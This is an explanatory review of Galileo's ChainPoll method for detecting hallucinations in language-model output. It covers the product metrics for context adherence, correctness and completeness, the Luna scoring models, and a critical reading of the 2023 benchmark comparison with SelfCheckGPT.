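# Galileo's ChainPoll and its metrics for detecting hallucination

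## How ChainPoll turns repeated judgments into a score

ChainPoll is a method for detecting hallucinations in the output of language models. A hallucination is a claim that is false or that the model's source text does not support. ChainPoll asks a language model, acting as judge, the same yes-or-no question about the output several times. The judge writes out its reasoning before each answer, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

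ChainPoll comes from Galileo, a company that sells software for testing and monitoring AI applications. *Introducing ChainPoll* (Sanyal and Friel, 2023) announced the method on 25 October 2023, and *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023), a paper dated 31 October, described it in full. Atindriyo Sanyal was Galileo's co-founder and chief technology officer, and Robert Friel was a machine learning engineer there. Cisco, the networking company, later announced that it intended to buy Galileo and expected to close the deal in the fourth quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. Splunk, a Cisco subsidiary that makes monitoring software, now reports that the purchase is complete and sells the product as Splunk Agent Observability. Splunk publishes the current documentation, and Galileo's older pages describe earlier versions of the product.

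Friel and Sanyal designed ChainPoll to detect two kinds of hallucination. An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world, which the judge has to detect without any supplied text. A closed-domain hallucination is a claim that the text supplied to the model does not support, whether or not the claim is true. If the supplied text misprints the Eiffel Tower's opening year as 1899, a response that repeats 1899 contains only an open-domain hallucination, while one that gives the correct year, 1889, contains only a closed-domain hallucination. Closed-domain hallucinations matter most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches documents or passages, called the context, and gives them to a model to answer from. ChainPoll has a version for each kind of hallucination, and they differ only in the prompt.

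Researchers evaluate a detector like this with a few standard measures. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated response above a random sound one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The other measures, unlike AUROC, depend on the cut-off score a user chooses for flagging responses. Precision is the share of flagged responses that contain hallucinations, recall is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If 20 of 100 responses contain hallucinations, and a detector flags 25 responses, 15 of which contain hallucinations, its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 0.67.

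### The steps of the algorithm

ChainPoll starts with a prompt that contains a response and any context, and asks a model whether the response contains a hallucination. The prompt also asks for a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. Friel and Sanyal worded this request so that it reliably produces a specific, systematic explanation, which they call "detailed CoT", but their paper does not include the wording.

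In the sample output, the judge evaluates a response that called a certain study a descriptive study of severe hospitalized influenza cases over five epidemic seasons. The judge restates that claim and writes that a document mentioning such a study would confirm it. It then goes through the four retrieved documents, finds no match, and concludes that they do not support the response.

A language model's reasoning can affect its verdict only if the reasoning comes first, because the model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it. Friel and Sanyal criticize an earlier method, G-Eval, for using prompts that either left out the chain of thought or had the model answer before explaining.

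G-Eval also has the model rate a response from 1 to 5, whereas ChainPoll's judge must end with yes or no. In early experiments, Friel and Sanyal found that yes-or-no judgments worked better than numeric scores even when they asked the judge only once. Galileo puts this down to ambiguity. On a 0-to-10 scale with no grading guide, nobody can tell what separates a 7 from an 8, and Galileo observed ratings that swung widely when it reran the same input through a rival tool. (Galileo later made an exception for its completeness metric, where the judge gives a number.)

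The software then repeats the question, typically five times. The repeats differ because a language model normally picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and sometimes to the opposite verdict. With $k$ repeats, and with $v_i$ equal to 1 if the $i$-th answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", the formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i .$$

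Four "yes" answers out of five give a score of 0.8. In the paper, "yes" means that the response contains a hallucination, so a high score is bad. Galileo's *Context Adherence Plus* defines the product's closed-domain metric the other way around, with "yes" meaning that the context supports the response, so a high score is good. A score of 0.8 in the paper corresponds only roughly to 0.2 in the product, because a judge may not give exactly opposite answers when the question is worded differently.

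### Averaging, batching and the choice of judge

Like self-consistency, an earlier technique for maths and logic problems, ChainPoll runs a chain of thought several times and combines the results. Self-consistency keeps the most common final answer, whereas ChainPoll averages the answers, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. In Galileo's example, the question is whether a set of documents supports a response, and two of three answers are yes. A majority vote would return "yes", while ChainPoll returns 0.667, which shows that the answers disagreed. Galileo interprets the score as combining a leaning towards yes or no with a degree of certainty, so 0.667 and 1.0 both lean towards yes, but 1.0 indicates more certainty.

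The product does not always show users whether the judgments were unanimous or split. An earlier version of Galileo's documentation described the correctness metric, which looks for open-domain hallucinations, as a continuous score from 0 to 1. Splunk now describes the same metric as true or false, which hides any split, though the software still collects several judgments.

Repeated judgments cost less when the software requests them together, because they share one prompt and the provider processes it only once. According to Galileo, OpenAI charges for all the output in a request for three responses but charges for the prompt only once, which cuts the prompt cost by two thirds compared with three separate requests. The saving is largest when the prompt is long and the answers are short, as is usual in RAG. For example, with a prompt of 4,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers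 bill) and explanations of 200 tokens each, three separate requests use 12,600 tokens, while one batched request uses 4,600. Longer reasoning or more repeats still raise the cost because all the output is charged at the full rate.

Friel and Sanyal also chose the judge model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for its low cost. They thought GPT-4 performed very well at the task but was too expensive for routine use. Several answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo cost much less than one from GPT-4. Galileo later made GPT-4o-mini the default, with three judges instead of five repeats, and let users set the number from 0 to 10. Splunk's *evaluators* reference for programmers lists GPT-4.1-mini with three judges as the current default for custom metrics. Splunk's correctness metric uses the larger GPT-4o.

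The programming function takes one model name and the number of judges, so three "judges" are three runs of the same model on the same prompt rather than three different models. This limits which errors the poll can correct.

### What polling can correct

Five answers allow only six scores (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), and three answers allow only four. The scores are also noisy. Suppose that a judge, over many runs, would answer "yes" 70% of the time for a response. A poll of five then gives 0.8 in 36% of cases, 0.6 in 31%, 1.0 in 17%, and 0.4 or less in 16%. The judge may well be equally likely to answer "yes" for two responses that score 0.6 and 0.8. This fits Galileo's advice to use the scores to find examples worth reviewing or to compare whole runs in aggregate, and not to take a lower score on a single example as proof of lower quality.

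More repeats would bring the score closer to that 70%, which is how often the judge answers "yes" to this prompt. This rate is not the probability that the response contains a hallucination, and Friel and Sanyal do not treat it as one. They assume only that a higher score means a hallucination is more likely.

Whether polling makes verdicts more accurate depends on how the judge does when it answers once. Suppose its answers are independent and each is right with probability $p$. The majority of five is right when at least three answers are:

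$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} p^{j} (1-p)^{5-j} .$$

At $p = 0.7$ this comes to 84%, a gain of 14 points over a single answer. At $p = 0.4$ it comes to 32%, below the 40% from a single answer. Polling therefore improves accuracy on cases the judge usually gets right and reduces it on cases the judge usually gets wrong.

Galileo's explanation of why polling works doesn't cover this second case. Galileo argues that valid reasoning always ends at the right answer, while invalid reasoning "can lead anywhere", so the right answer collects the most votes. That holds for a maths problem with many possible wrong answers. If each attempt is right 40% of the time and the wrong attempts all produce different numbers, the right answer wins outright in 66% of polls of five, since two matching votes are enough. ChainPoll borrows this idea from self-consistency but applies it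 to yes-or-no questions, where it helps least because there is only one wrong answer and every wrong vote goes to it. The same 40% then yields the 32% above.

It is reasonable to assume that repeated runs on one response are independent, because each run draws fresh randomness. But $p$ varies from response to response. A judge might be right 90% of the time on the easier 60% of cases and 40% of the time on the other 40%. Its single answers would be 70% accurate overall, the same as in the favourable example. A majority of five would raise this to only 72%, because it improves accuracy on the easy cases but reduces it on the hard ones. A majority of nine would give 71%, and with more repeats the figure would fall towards 60%, as the judge becomes reliably right on the easy cases and reliably wrong on the hard ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why more judges don't make the score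 more accurate in general, contrary to the advice in Splunk's *Custom LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluators*. More judges do reliably make the score more stable. Splunk claims this too, saying that extra judges reduce the influence of a single outlying judgment.

ChainPoll's averaging reduces the problem somewhat because users can choose a cut-off other than one half. If a judge is too lenient and answers "supported" 60% of the time for bad responses and 95% for good ones, a majority vote passes most of both. Their average scores still differ, so a stricter cut-off catches many of the bad ones. No cut-off helps when the judge misreads a particular kind of bad response and gives it the same scores as good ones.

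Galileo has published little evidence on how these effects balance in practice. Friel and Sanyal tested a version of ChainPoll that kept the polling but replaced the detailed prompt with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, and it did worse on all four of their datasets. They reported no version that used the detailed prompt and asked only once, so their results do not separate the effect of polling from that of the prompt. Galileo's *RAG Quality Metrics using ChainPoll* describes the closest thing to a direct test. Galileo had prototyped two metrics that assess which retrieved passages a response used, and it dropped polling from both after finding that it gave "minimal quality lift" over a single answer.

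According to the same page, ChainPoll closes much of the quality gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, but this claim covers the prompt and the polling together. A newer result also leaves the effect of polling unclear. Splunk's *Context Adherence* reports an F1 of 0.90 on an internal dataset with human expert labels, both for GPT-4.1 and for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini with three judges. A small model can evidently match a large one on this task, but without a figure for GPT-4.1-mini with one judge, it is unclear whether the two extra runs contributed.

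### The explanation shown to the user

Each run of the judge produces a written argument, and ChainPoll reuses one of them to explain the score. Galileo's product always shows an explanation that agrees with the majority. If three of five answers find a response supported, the user sees an argument that it is supported. The user doesn't see the two opposing arguments, though they may be the most worth reading when the vote is so close. Custom metrics work in much the same way. According to Splunk's *Prompt engineering* guide, the software adds an instruction to think step by step before the final answer, and the resulting reasoning is used as the explanation.

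A written chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. Friel and Sanyal acknowledge this worry and cite work by Tamera Lanham and colleagues on measuring the faithfulness of such reasoning. They reply that faithfulness doesn't matter for this use, because an explanation that supports a verdict is still an argument for it. If the argument is correct, the user gains from reading it even if the model reached its verdict some other way.

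The reply works for a reader who checks the argument. In the influenza example, anyone can open the four documents and see whether one of them describes the study. The reply is less useful to a reader who trusts the explanation without checking it. Friel and Sanyal found the judge's explanations "coherent and frequently convincing", and a convincing argument for a wrong verdict does more harm than a score alone would. The reply also doesn't help a developer who wants to repair the judge by rewriting the prompt, because a mistake in the displayed reasoning may have played no part in the verdict.

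Research since 2023 still gives reason to doubt that a model's explanations show how it reached its answers, but it hasn't given users an easy test. In a common experiment, researchers make a small change to a model's input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what made the difference. Some of the resulting measures are very sensitive to how wordy the explanation is, since an explanation that mentions nearly everything will also mention the decisive detail. ChainPoll's prompt elicits wordy explanations of this kind, so their thoroughness is weak evidence that they record how the judge reached its verdict.

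## What context adherence, correctness and completeness measure

Galileo's three main ChainPoll metrics are context adherence, which measures whether the context supports a response; correctness, which measures whether the response is true; and completeness, which measures whether it covers the relevant information in the context. A response can score well on one metric and poorly on another, most obviously when the context contains an error.

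Suppose a user asks a RAG system when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon and how many of its crew walked there. The system retrieves a passage which states that Apollo 11 landed in July 1968 and that two of its crew walked on the surface. The number is right, but the landing took place in July 1969. The table gives the results that a judge making no mistakes would reach for three possible responses.

| Response | Context adherence | Correctness | Completeness |
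|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: "It landed in July 1968, and two of the crew walked on the Moon." | 1 | False | 1 |
| Corrected: "It landed in July 1969, and two of the crew walked on the Moon." | 0 | True | 0.5 or 1 |
| Partial: "Two of the crew walked on the Moon." | 1 | True | 0.5 |

The faithful response gets the highest scores for adherence and completeness, although its date is false. The partial response is the only one without a hallucination of either kind, yet it gets 0.5 for completeness. Completeness detects omissions, so a user who treats it as a hallucination score will prefer the response with the false date.

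### Context adherence

For context adherence, the judge sees the user's question, the retrieved documents and the response. *Luna-2* (Goel, Dsouza and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a later team at Galileo, includes the ChainPoll prompt used in its tests. Under that prompt, the judge must decide whether the documents supported the answer and give a verdict of "true" or "false".

The score is a share of verdicts, not the share of the response that the context supports, so 0.67 doesn't mean "two thirds supported". Galileo defines an adherent response as one that contains only information from the context, so a response with one unsupported sentence among ten should get the same 0 as one that is entirely invented. The corrected response gets 0 for this reason, although half of it comes straight from the passage.

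The rubric in the printed prompt only restates the question. The prompt has no rule for partly supported responses and no instruction to ignore outside knowledge, so a judge model that has learned the date of the Apollo 11 landing might pass the corrected response simply because its date is right.

A score near 0 means that the response probably contains facts that are missing from the context. Galileo recommends making sure that the document database holds the information needed to answer, and instructing the model to stick to the context. In the Apollo example, that instruction would raise adherence from 0 to 1 but make the answer wrong, because the model would repeat the passage's error instead of correcting it. The adherence score doesn't show that the passage is what needs fixing.

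### Correctness

For correctness, the judge has no source to check the response against, so it relies on what it learned in training. Splunk prompts it to judge whether the information in the response is accurate. Splunk's advice still refers to "low" correctness scores, which must mean "false" because the metric now reports only true or false. A false result suggests that the response contains at least one false claim, but again it does not show how many.

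The main weakness of this metric, which Galileo acknowledges in an older guide to hallucinations, is that its results "are only as good as those models' knowledge base". A judge can catch the wrong year for Apollo 11 because the landing is famous. If the passage misstated a company's refund period and the response repeated it, the judge could not recognise the error. Nor could it recognise errors about events after its training. Polling doesn't help, because every run draws on the same knowledge. A judge may also share a misconception with the model that wrote the response, particularly if both were trained on similar text.

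Correctness is more informative about general knowledge than about the private documents that many RAG systems are built to search. For critical applications, Splunk recommends automated fact-checking against trusted databases and notes that even human experts can disagree about some facts.

Context adherence and correctness are more useful together. High adherence with a "false" for correctness, as with the faithful response, points to an error in the context. Low adherence with a "true" for correctness, as with the corrected response, suggests that the model answered from its own knowledge. Both interpretations assume that the judge model has reliable knowledge of the subject.

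### Completeness

Completeness uses a modified version of the basic ChainPoll method. According to Galileo's *Completeness Plus*, the judge estimates what fraction of the relevant information in the context the response covered. Each run produces an explanation and a number between 0 and 1. The software averages the numbers and shows the explanation from the run whose number is closest to the average. In Galileo's example, runs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give a score of 0.5, and the user sees the explanation from the 0.5 run. Runs of 0, 0.5 and 1 would give the same score and could give the same explanation, so the user can't tell whether the runs agreed closely or differed widely.

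Friel and Sanyal found that yes-or-no answers worked better than numbers for detecting hallucinations. For the completeness metric, Galileo tried both and found that averaged numbers gave "more useful and interpretable scores". These findings are compatible because a response can be partly complete. With a yes-or-no question, a partly complete response would score 0, the same as one that covered nothing.

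Asking for a fraction gives the score a clearer meaning than a bare rating, but it is still ambiguous because the judge has to decide which information is relevant and how to divide it up. The partial response gets 0.5 if the judge counts the landing date as one fact, since it then covers one fact of two, and 0.33 if the judge counts the month and year separately. The corrected response is harder to score because it answers the question about the date but doesn't reproduce the date in the passage. It gets 1 if the judge accepts this as coverage and 0.5 if not.

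Splunk's *Completeness* compares context adherence to precision and completeness to recall. Completeness does resemble recall, since it estimates how much of the relevant material the response includes. Adherence is less like precision, because precision is a share of items, while the adherence score is a share of verdicts, each on the whole response.

A low completeness score indicates that the response left out relevant material. Splunk suggests remedies such as telling the model to use all the relevant information it finds, with a warning not to pad responses with irrelevant material to raise the score. The score covers only what the system retrieved, so if the search missed the most important document, a response can omit everything in it and still get 1.

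### Two accounts of what completeness compares

Splunk's documentation describes completeness in two incompatible ways. It defines the metric as how thoroughly a response covered "the relevant information available in the context provided". But its guide to using retrieved data describes the judge as comparing the response "against its own knowledge of the topic". Galileo's documentation includes the same guide, with little difference beyond the product's name.

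In the Apollo example, the faithful response is complete under the definition, but under the guide's account, a judge that knows the real date should mark the response down for omitting it. The guide also acknowledges that the metric cannot detect missing information that falls outside general knowledge. If so, a company searching its internal documents could not rely on completeness to find omissions, although that is an obvious use for the metric.

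The guide's worked example is consistent with both interpretations of completeness. A basic system that retrieves one document about the discovery of penicillin scores 75%, while an improved system that retrieves ten or more scores 100%. The higher score makes sense if the judge compares the answer with its own knowledge, since one document may lack some of those facts. Under the definition, extra documents would add information to cover and could lower the score. But the improved system's prompt also included an instruction to use all the relevant information, which should raise the score under either interpretation.

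The definition has better support. Galileo's description of the calculation agrees with it, as does its research summary, in which the judge assesses the relationship between the response, the retrieved context and the question. A user could test this by writing a context about a fictional company and scoring a response that leaves out half the facts in it. The judge could get these facts only from the context, so if the score falls, the judge must be using the context.

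### Chunk attribution and chunk utilization

Two further metrics assess the retrieved passages, or chunks. Splunk's *Chunk Attribution Utilization* defines chunk attribution as whether a chunk affected the response. Chunk utilization is the fraction of the chunk's text that affected it. In Galileo's *Chunk Utilization Plus*, a value of 0.5 means that some of the text was extraneous. In Splunk's example, a user asks about the health benefits of green tea and the system retrieves three chunks, one of them about how black tea is made. The response draws on the other two, so the black-tea chunk counts as "not attributed".

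Galileo dropped polling from both metrics because it added little. To measure utilization, Galileo split each chunk into sentences, gave each sentence a short key, and asked the judge to list the keys of the sentences that the response used. Listing keys used fewer tokens than copying out the sentences. Splunk now computes utilization with a small trained model that estimates the probability that each context token affected the response. The score is the share of tokens with a high probability.

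Neither metric detects hallucinations, and a judge cannot observe whether a chunk had an "effect" on the response. The judge is given only the chunk and the finished response, so it can only check whether their contents overlap. A model may have learned in training that green tea contains antioxidants, and would have mentioned them without the chunk. When Galileo evaluated its attribution metric, it addressed this problem by generating "counterfactual" responses without some of the chunks. This tests influence more directly, but the product does not do it for each score.

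### How Luna scores context adherence without polling

Luna is Galileo's family of small models trained to score responses without the cost and delay of polling a large judge. In *Luna*, Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) started from a 440-million-parameter model already trained to recognise whether one text implies another, then trained it to estimate the probability that the context supports each token in a response.

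A long context has to go through this model in pieces. The software divides it into windows, each containing the whole question, the whole response and a part of the context. If $p_j^{(i)}$ is the support for response token $j$ in window $i$, the calculation is

$$p_j = \max_i p_j^{(i)}, \qquad P_{\text{support}} = \min_j p_j, \qquad P_{\text{hallucination}} = 1 - P_{\text{support}} .$$

The maximum is taken first because the evidence for different parts of a response may lie in different windows. Suppose the Apollo passage is longer, with the date in one window and the number of moonwalkers in another. In the faithful response, the date might score 0.95 in the first window and 0.05 in the second, while the number scores 0.10 and 0.90. The maxima are 0.95 and 0.90, so the support for the whole response is the lower of these, 0.90, and its hallucination score is 0.10. A model that scored the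 whole response once per window would rate it unsupported both times. In the corrected response, "1969" might score 0.05 in both windows, which makes the hallucination score 0.95 however well the context supports the rest.

Under this method, one window that supports a claim outweighs any number that contradict it. Luna also has trouble with claims that depend on two windows, such as the difference between two figures that appear far apart, because it never processes both figures together. Longer responses are more likely to score badly, because the score is that of the worst token.

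The token scores can help users find the problem, but they probably identify the sentence more reliably than the word. This is because Belyi and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to label the training data sentence by sentence, and treated every token in a partly supported sentence as unsupported. They also concede that Luna is too small to hold the world knowledge needed to detect open-domain hallucinations, so it can replace the judge for context adherence but not for correctness.

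Luna-2 uses a different design. Goel and colleagues start with a small generative model, such as the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each metric. The base model stays fixed and all the metrics share it. For context adherence, the prompt contains the question, answer and documents, and asks whether the documents fully support the answer. The model must reply with one token, "true" or "false". Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a raw score $s$ to every token in its vocabulary, and Luna-2 uses only two of these:

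$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{true}}}}{e^{s_{\text{true}}} + e^{s_{\text{false}}}} .$$

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.60, "false" 0.20 and all other tokens 0.20 between them, the adherence score is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. ChainPoll runs its judge repeatedly to estimate the probability of a yes verdict, whereas Luna-2 gets a probability directly from one pass. The single pass avoids sampling noise and takes about 150 milliseconds on a typical input, compared with about 3 seconds for GPT-4.1. But Luna-2 writes no reasoning before its verdict, so the user has no explanation to check.

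Goel and colleagues call the resulting scores calibrated, which would mean that about 75% of responses scoring 0.75 are sound. But their ROC curves measure only how well the scores rank responses, and dividing by the sum of two probabilities does not in itself calibrate them.

Splunk now also advertises a product called Eval-G1, which is probably Luna-2 under a new name or a close successor. Splunk's *Eval-G1 evaluation models* describes the same design, with a single-token verdict, a probability, and small adapters on one shared base model. The page's web address still contains the words "luna evaluation models". Splunk's *Luna Studio* and the "evaluation tuner" for Eval-G1 both build evaluators from examples that people have labelled. However, Splunk does not state that it renamed Luna-2, and its documentation and *Agent and model evaluation* still use the Luna name.

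## The 2023 comparison with SelfCheckGPT and other methods

Friel and Sanyal's own paper provided the first evidence that ChainPoll works. It compared ChainPoll with five other detection methods on four datasets, and ChainPoll had the highest AUROC on all four. The closest competitor overall was SelfCheckGPT, which also runs a model repeatedly, but at a different step.

### How SelfCheckGPT works, and what it misses

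Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) proposed SelfCheckGPT, a detector that needs neither a database of facts nor access to a model's internal probabilities. It sends the original prompt to the same model again, 20 times in the main experiments, and checks whether the new responses agree with the first. They assumed that facts the model has learned would recur across responses, while invented details would vary. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of the first response, then averages those scores to rate the whole response.

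SelfCheckGPT's variants differ in how they measure agreement. One uses BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are by comparing a language model's internal representations of their words. The n-gram variant builds a simple model of word frequencies from the extra responses and flags a word in the original response as suspicious if it rarely appears in the others.

SelfCheckGPT generates further responses to the same prompt and checks whether they agree with the original, while ChainPoll has a judge model assess the original response several times. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney". If the model has not firmly learned any answer, the 20 further responses might include 9 for Sydney, 8 for Canberra and 3 for Melbourne, and this disagreement raises the hallucination score. If the model has firmly learned the wrong answer, all 20 will be "Sydney",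 and SelfCheckGPT will give the answer a low hallucination score. A ChainPoll judge can catch the error in both cases if it has learned the right capital. If it has learned the same wrong answer, it will miss the error unless a supplied document names Canberra.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested detectors on errors of this kind. They called an error self-consistent if a model's default answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They used two sets of questions and four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One detector, semantic entropy, resembles SelfCheckGPT in sampling several responses and measuring how much their meanings vary. Its AUROC, averaged over the models and question sets, was 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent errors. Another detector, which asked the model whether its own answer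 was true, averaged 0.79 on the varying errors and 0.66 on the self-consistent ones.

Semantic entropy's performance collapsed partly because the researchers selected these errors for their lack of disagreement. The other result is more informative because it shows that a model can detect some of its own errors even when it makes them every time. That detector prompted the model for a verdict without written reasoning, so it only roughly approximates ChainPoll.

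A judge from a different model family may do better still. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A larger model from the same family is less promising, since Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors stayed about as common, or became slightly more common, as models grew.

### The other four methods

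In G-Eval (Liu, Iter and colleagues, *G-EVAL*, 2023), a model writes one set of general evaluation steps and uses it to rate every response from 1 to 5. The model is asked only for a rating, and the final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one.

GPTScore (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) puts an instruction such as "write a factually consistent summary" before a text and measures the probability a model assigns to the text. A fluent false sentence can be highly probable. TRUE's developers released a large model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another. This model needs a source text, so Friel and Sanyal could use it only for closed-domain hallucinations.

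Pseudo-entropy is Friel and Sanyal's measure of a model's uncertainty about each next token. They calculated it from the five or six probabilities that OpenAI's API returned. The API returned none for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they used probabilities from an older model, text-curie-001. The score therefore measures text-curie-001's uncertainty about text that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote.

### RealHall and its labels

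Friel and Sanyal built a benchmark called RealHall from tasks that resembled practical use and still caused strong models to hallucinate. For open-domain hallucinations, they chose Open Assistant prompts, which are requests to an AI assistant, and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA without reference documents. For closed-domain hallucinations, they chose questions about Covid-19 from COVID-QA, paired with retrieved documents, and DROP, whose questions require reasoning such as counting or arithmetic over a passage.

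Friel and Sanyal rejected about a dozen other datasets. News summarization was too easy. GPT-4 marked 20% of the summaries in SummEval, a popular benchmark, as containing hallucinations, but only 3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries of the same documents. Most of HaluEval used hallucinations that ChatGPT had produced on request. In its question-answering part, these averaged 66 characters, compared with 14 for the answers without hallucinations, so a detector could have scored well by measuring length. In NarrativeQA, GPT-4 marked 12% of the official answers as hallucinated, compared with 8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. Friel and Sanyal traced this to questions that the supplied summaries didn't answer.

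They also rejected the dataset of biographies on which Manakul and colleagues had tested SelfCheckGPT. It covered a single narrow task, and some of the examples without hallucinations were Wikipedia pages that the model had memorized word for word. These are good reasons, but the comparison then tested every rival on unfamiliar datasets chosen by ChainPoll's developers. It left out both SelfCheckGPT's original test set and SummEval, on which G-Eval and GPTScore had been tested.

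GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote most of the responses in the experiments. Each response then needed a label showing whether it contained any hallucination, and the source of the labels varied:

- **Open Assistant:** human annotators labelled responses in the earliest experiments.
- **TriviaQA and COVID-QA:** GPT-4 was the only annotator.
- **DROP:** a formula compared the words in the response with those in the official answer, and any overlap counted as sound.

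The DROP rule is crude. If the official answer is "John Adams" and the model answers "John Brown", the rule labels the answer "sound" because the first names match. Friel and Sanyal set the threshold at zero because that value agreed best with GPT-4, so GPT-4 also influenced the labels on this dataset.

### The results

The table gives the AUROC of each method. "Ordinary prompt" is the version of ChainPoll without the detailed chain of thought.

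| Method | Open Assistant | TriviaQA | COVID-QA | DROP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainPoll | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.785 | 0.794 | 0.781 |
| ChainPoll, ordinary prompt | 0.629 | 0.818 | 0.707 | 0.537 | 0.673 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.555 | 0.784 | 0.686 | 0.665 | 0.673 |
| SelfCheckGPT, n-gram | 0.516 | 0.757 | 0.581 | 0.722 | 0.644 |
| TRUE | – | – | 0.727 | 0.459 | 0.593 (two datasets) |
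| G-Eval | 0.533 | 0.615 | 0.650 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| Pseudo-entropy | 0.520 | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.551 |
| GPTScore | 0.487 | 0.492 | 0.622 | 0.494 | 0.524 |

In their abstract, Friel and Sanyal claim that ChainPoll outperforms the next best method by 11% and "industry standards" by more than 23%. These are differences in percentage points of AUROC. ChainPoll's score of 0.781 is 0.108 above that of the BERTScore variant of SelfCheckGPT, or 16% higher in relative terms. The abstract doesn't name the industry standards, but the 23% figure matches ChainPoll's lead of 0.230 over pseudo-entropy, Friel and Sanyal's own measure.

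Given one hallucinated and one sound response, ChainPoll ranks them correctly about 78% of the time, compared with about 67% for SelfCheckGPT. That is a useful improvement, though ChainPoll still gets more than one pair in five wrong. It also does worst on Open Assistant, the dataset closest to everyday chatbot use.

The paper gives neither the sizes of the datasets nor any margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller leads are due to chance. With 100 hallucinated responses and 100 sound ones, an AUROC near 0.70 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07. With 1,000 of each, the margin would be about ±0.02. ChainPoll's lead of 0.058 over TRUE on COVID-QA could be chance if the dataset was the smaller size, but almost certainly not if it was the larger.

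Friel and Sanyal also emphasize that ChainPoll costs less to run, since it needs 5 extra model outputs per response and SelfCheckGPT needs 20. But ChainPoll's outputs can be longer. For a 20-token trivia answer, SelfCheckGPT generates about 400 tokens, while five 200-token ChainPoll explanations total 1,000. ChainPoll's advantage in output is clearest for long responses. *KEA Explain* (2025), a paper on another detection method, criticizes both methods for requiring many model queries. It also criticizes both for lacking explainability, which is hard to reconcile with ChainPoll's written argument for each verdict.

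### How much of the lead came from the prompt

With an ordinary reasoning prompt, ChainPoll's average falls to 0.673, level with SelfCheckGPT. Its average lead over SelfCheckGPT therefore depends entirely on the detailed prompt. Friel and Sanyal did not publish that prompt, so nobody outside Galileo can rerun the higher-scoring version.

ChainPoll's performance varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Even with the ordinary prompt, it beats both variants of SelfCheckGPT on Open Assistant, TriviaQA and COVID-QA, although TRUE beats it on COVID-QA. It averages 0.718 over these three datasets, against 0.675 for the BERTScore variant. On DROP it scores 0.537, little better than guessing, and the detailed prompt adds 0.257. Friel and Sanyal attribute that gain to chain-of-thought prompting, which they consider valuable on tasks that need discrete reasoning. This is plausible,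 since a judge that doesn't redo the count or the subtraction has little basis for deciding whether the answer is correct.

How much the detailed prompt helps probably depends on the task. In tasks that resemble DROP, such as checking a calculation over a financial table, whether the metric works at all could depend on the wording of the judge's prompt. On the other three datasets, the detailed prompt adds between 0.029 and 0.078.

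### Stronger rivals that the comparison left out

Friel and Sanyal described three variants of SelfCheckGPT and tested two, leaving out one based on generated quiz questions because of its cost. The final version of the SelfCheckGPT paper has five variants. One of the additional two uses a model trained for natural language inference, as TRUE does, to check whether the extra responses contradict a sentence. The other asks a language model whether each extra response supports the sentence. On the biographies dataset, both did much better than the BERTScore and n-gram variants.

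Manakul and colleagues posted that final version on 11 October 2023, two weeks before Galileo announced ChainPoll. Friel and Sanyal may well have finished their experiments by then, so the omission is understandable, but their 11-point lead is over a weaker form of SelfCheckGPT than the one available when their paper came out. The prompt-based variant would have been an especially useful comparison because it also asks a language model a yes-or-no question and averages the answers. Testing it against ChainPoll would have shown more directly whether the extra responses help a judge.

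Friel and Sanyal also tested a weaker form of G-Eval, running it with GPT-3.5 Turbo and excluding the GPT-4 version as too expensive. Liu and colleagues had found that G-Eval's rank correlation with human judgments on QAGS, a benchmark for hallucinations in summaries, was 0.611 with GPT-4 but only 0.461 with GPT-3.5. The RealHall results therefore support ChainPoll as a better way to use a cheap model as a judge, which was Galileo's aim, but they don't show that it beats G-Eval with GPT-4.

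Friel and Sanyal used the original code and prompts for earlier methods where they could. They wrote "lightly-adapted versions" of the G-Eval and GPTScore prompts for RealHall, because the originals were specific to tasks such as summarization, but they engineered ChainPoll's prompt carefully. Since prompt wording mattered so much for ChainPoll, more work on G-Eval's prompt might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

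### GPT models as writer, judge and annotator

GPT-3.5 Turbo had written most of the responses it judged, and GPT-4, from the same company, supplied many of the labels. Friel and Sanyal defend the labels by reporting that GPT-4 disagreed with their human annotators no more often than the annotators disagreed with one another. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 was about as reliable as a person on the Open Assistant prompts, which the humans annotated. It is weaker evidence for medical questions with retrieved documents. GPT-4 could also disagree with people at a similar rate but make different kinds of mistakes, because it may repeatedly accept the same false claims as GPT-3.5 Turbo, while people may disagree on scattered borderline cases.

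Errors shared by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo would inflate the results. If both models had learned the same false fact, GPT-4 would label a response containing it "sound", ChainPoll would give the response a low hallucination score, and the benchmark would count this as a success. SelfCheckGPT could benefit in the same way, because GPT-3.5 Turbo would tend to repeat the false fact in its other responses.

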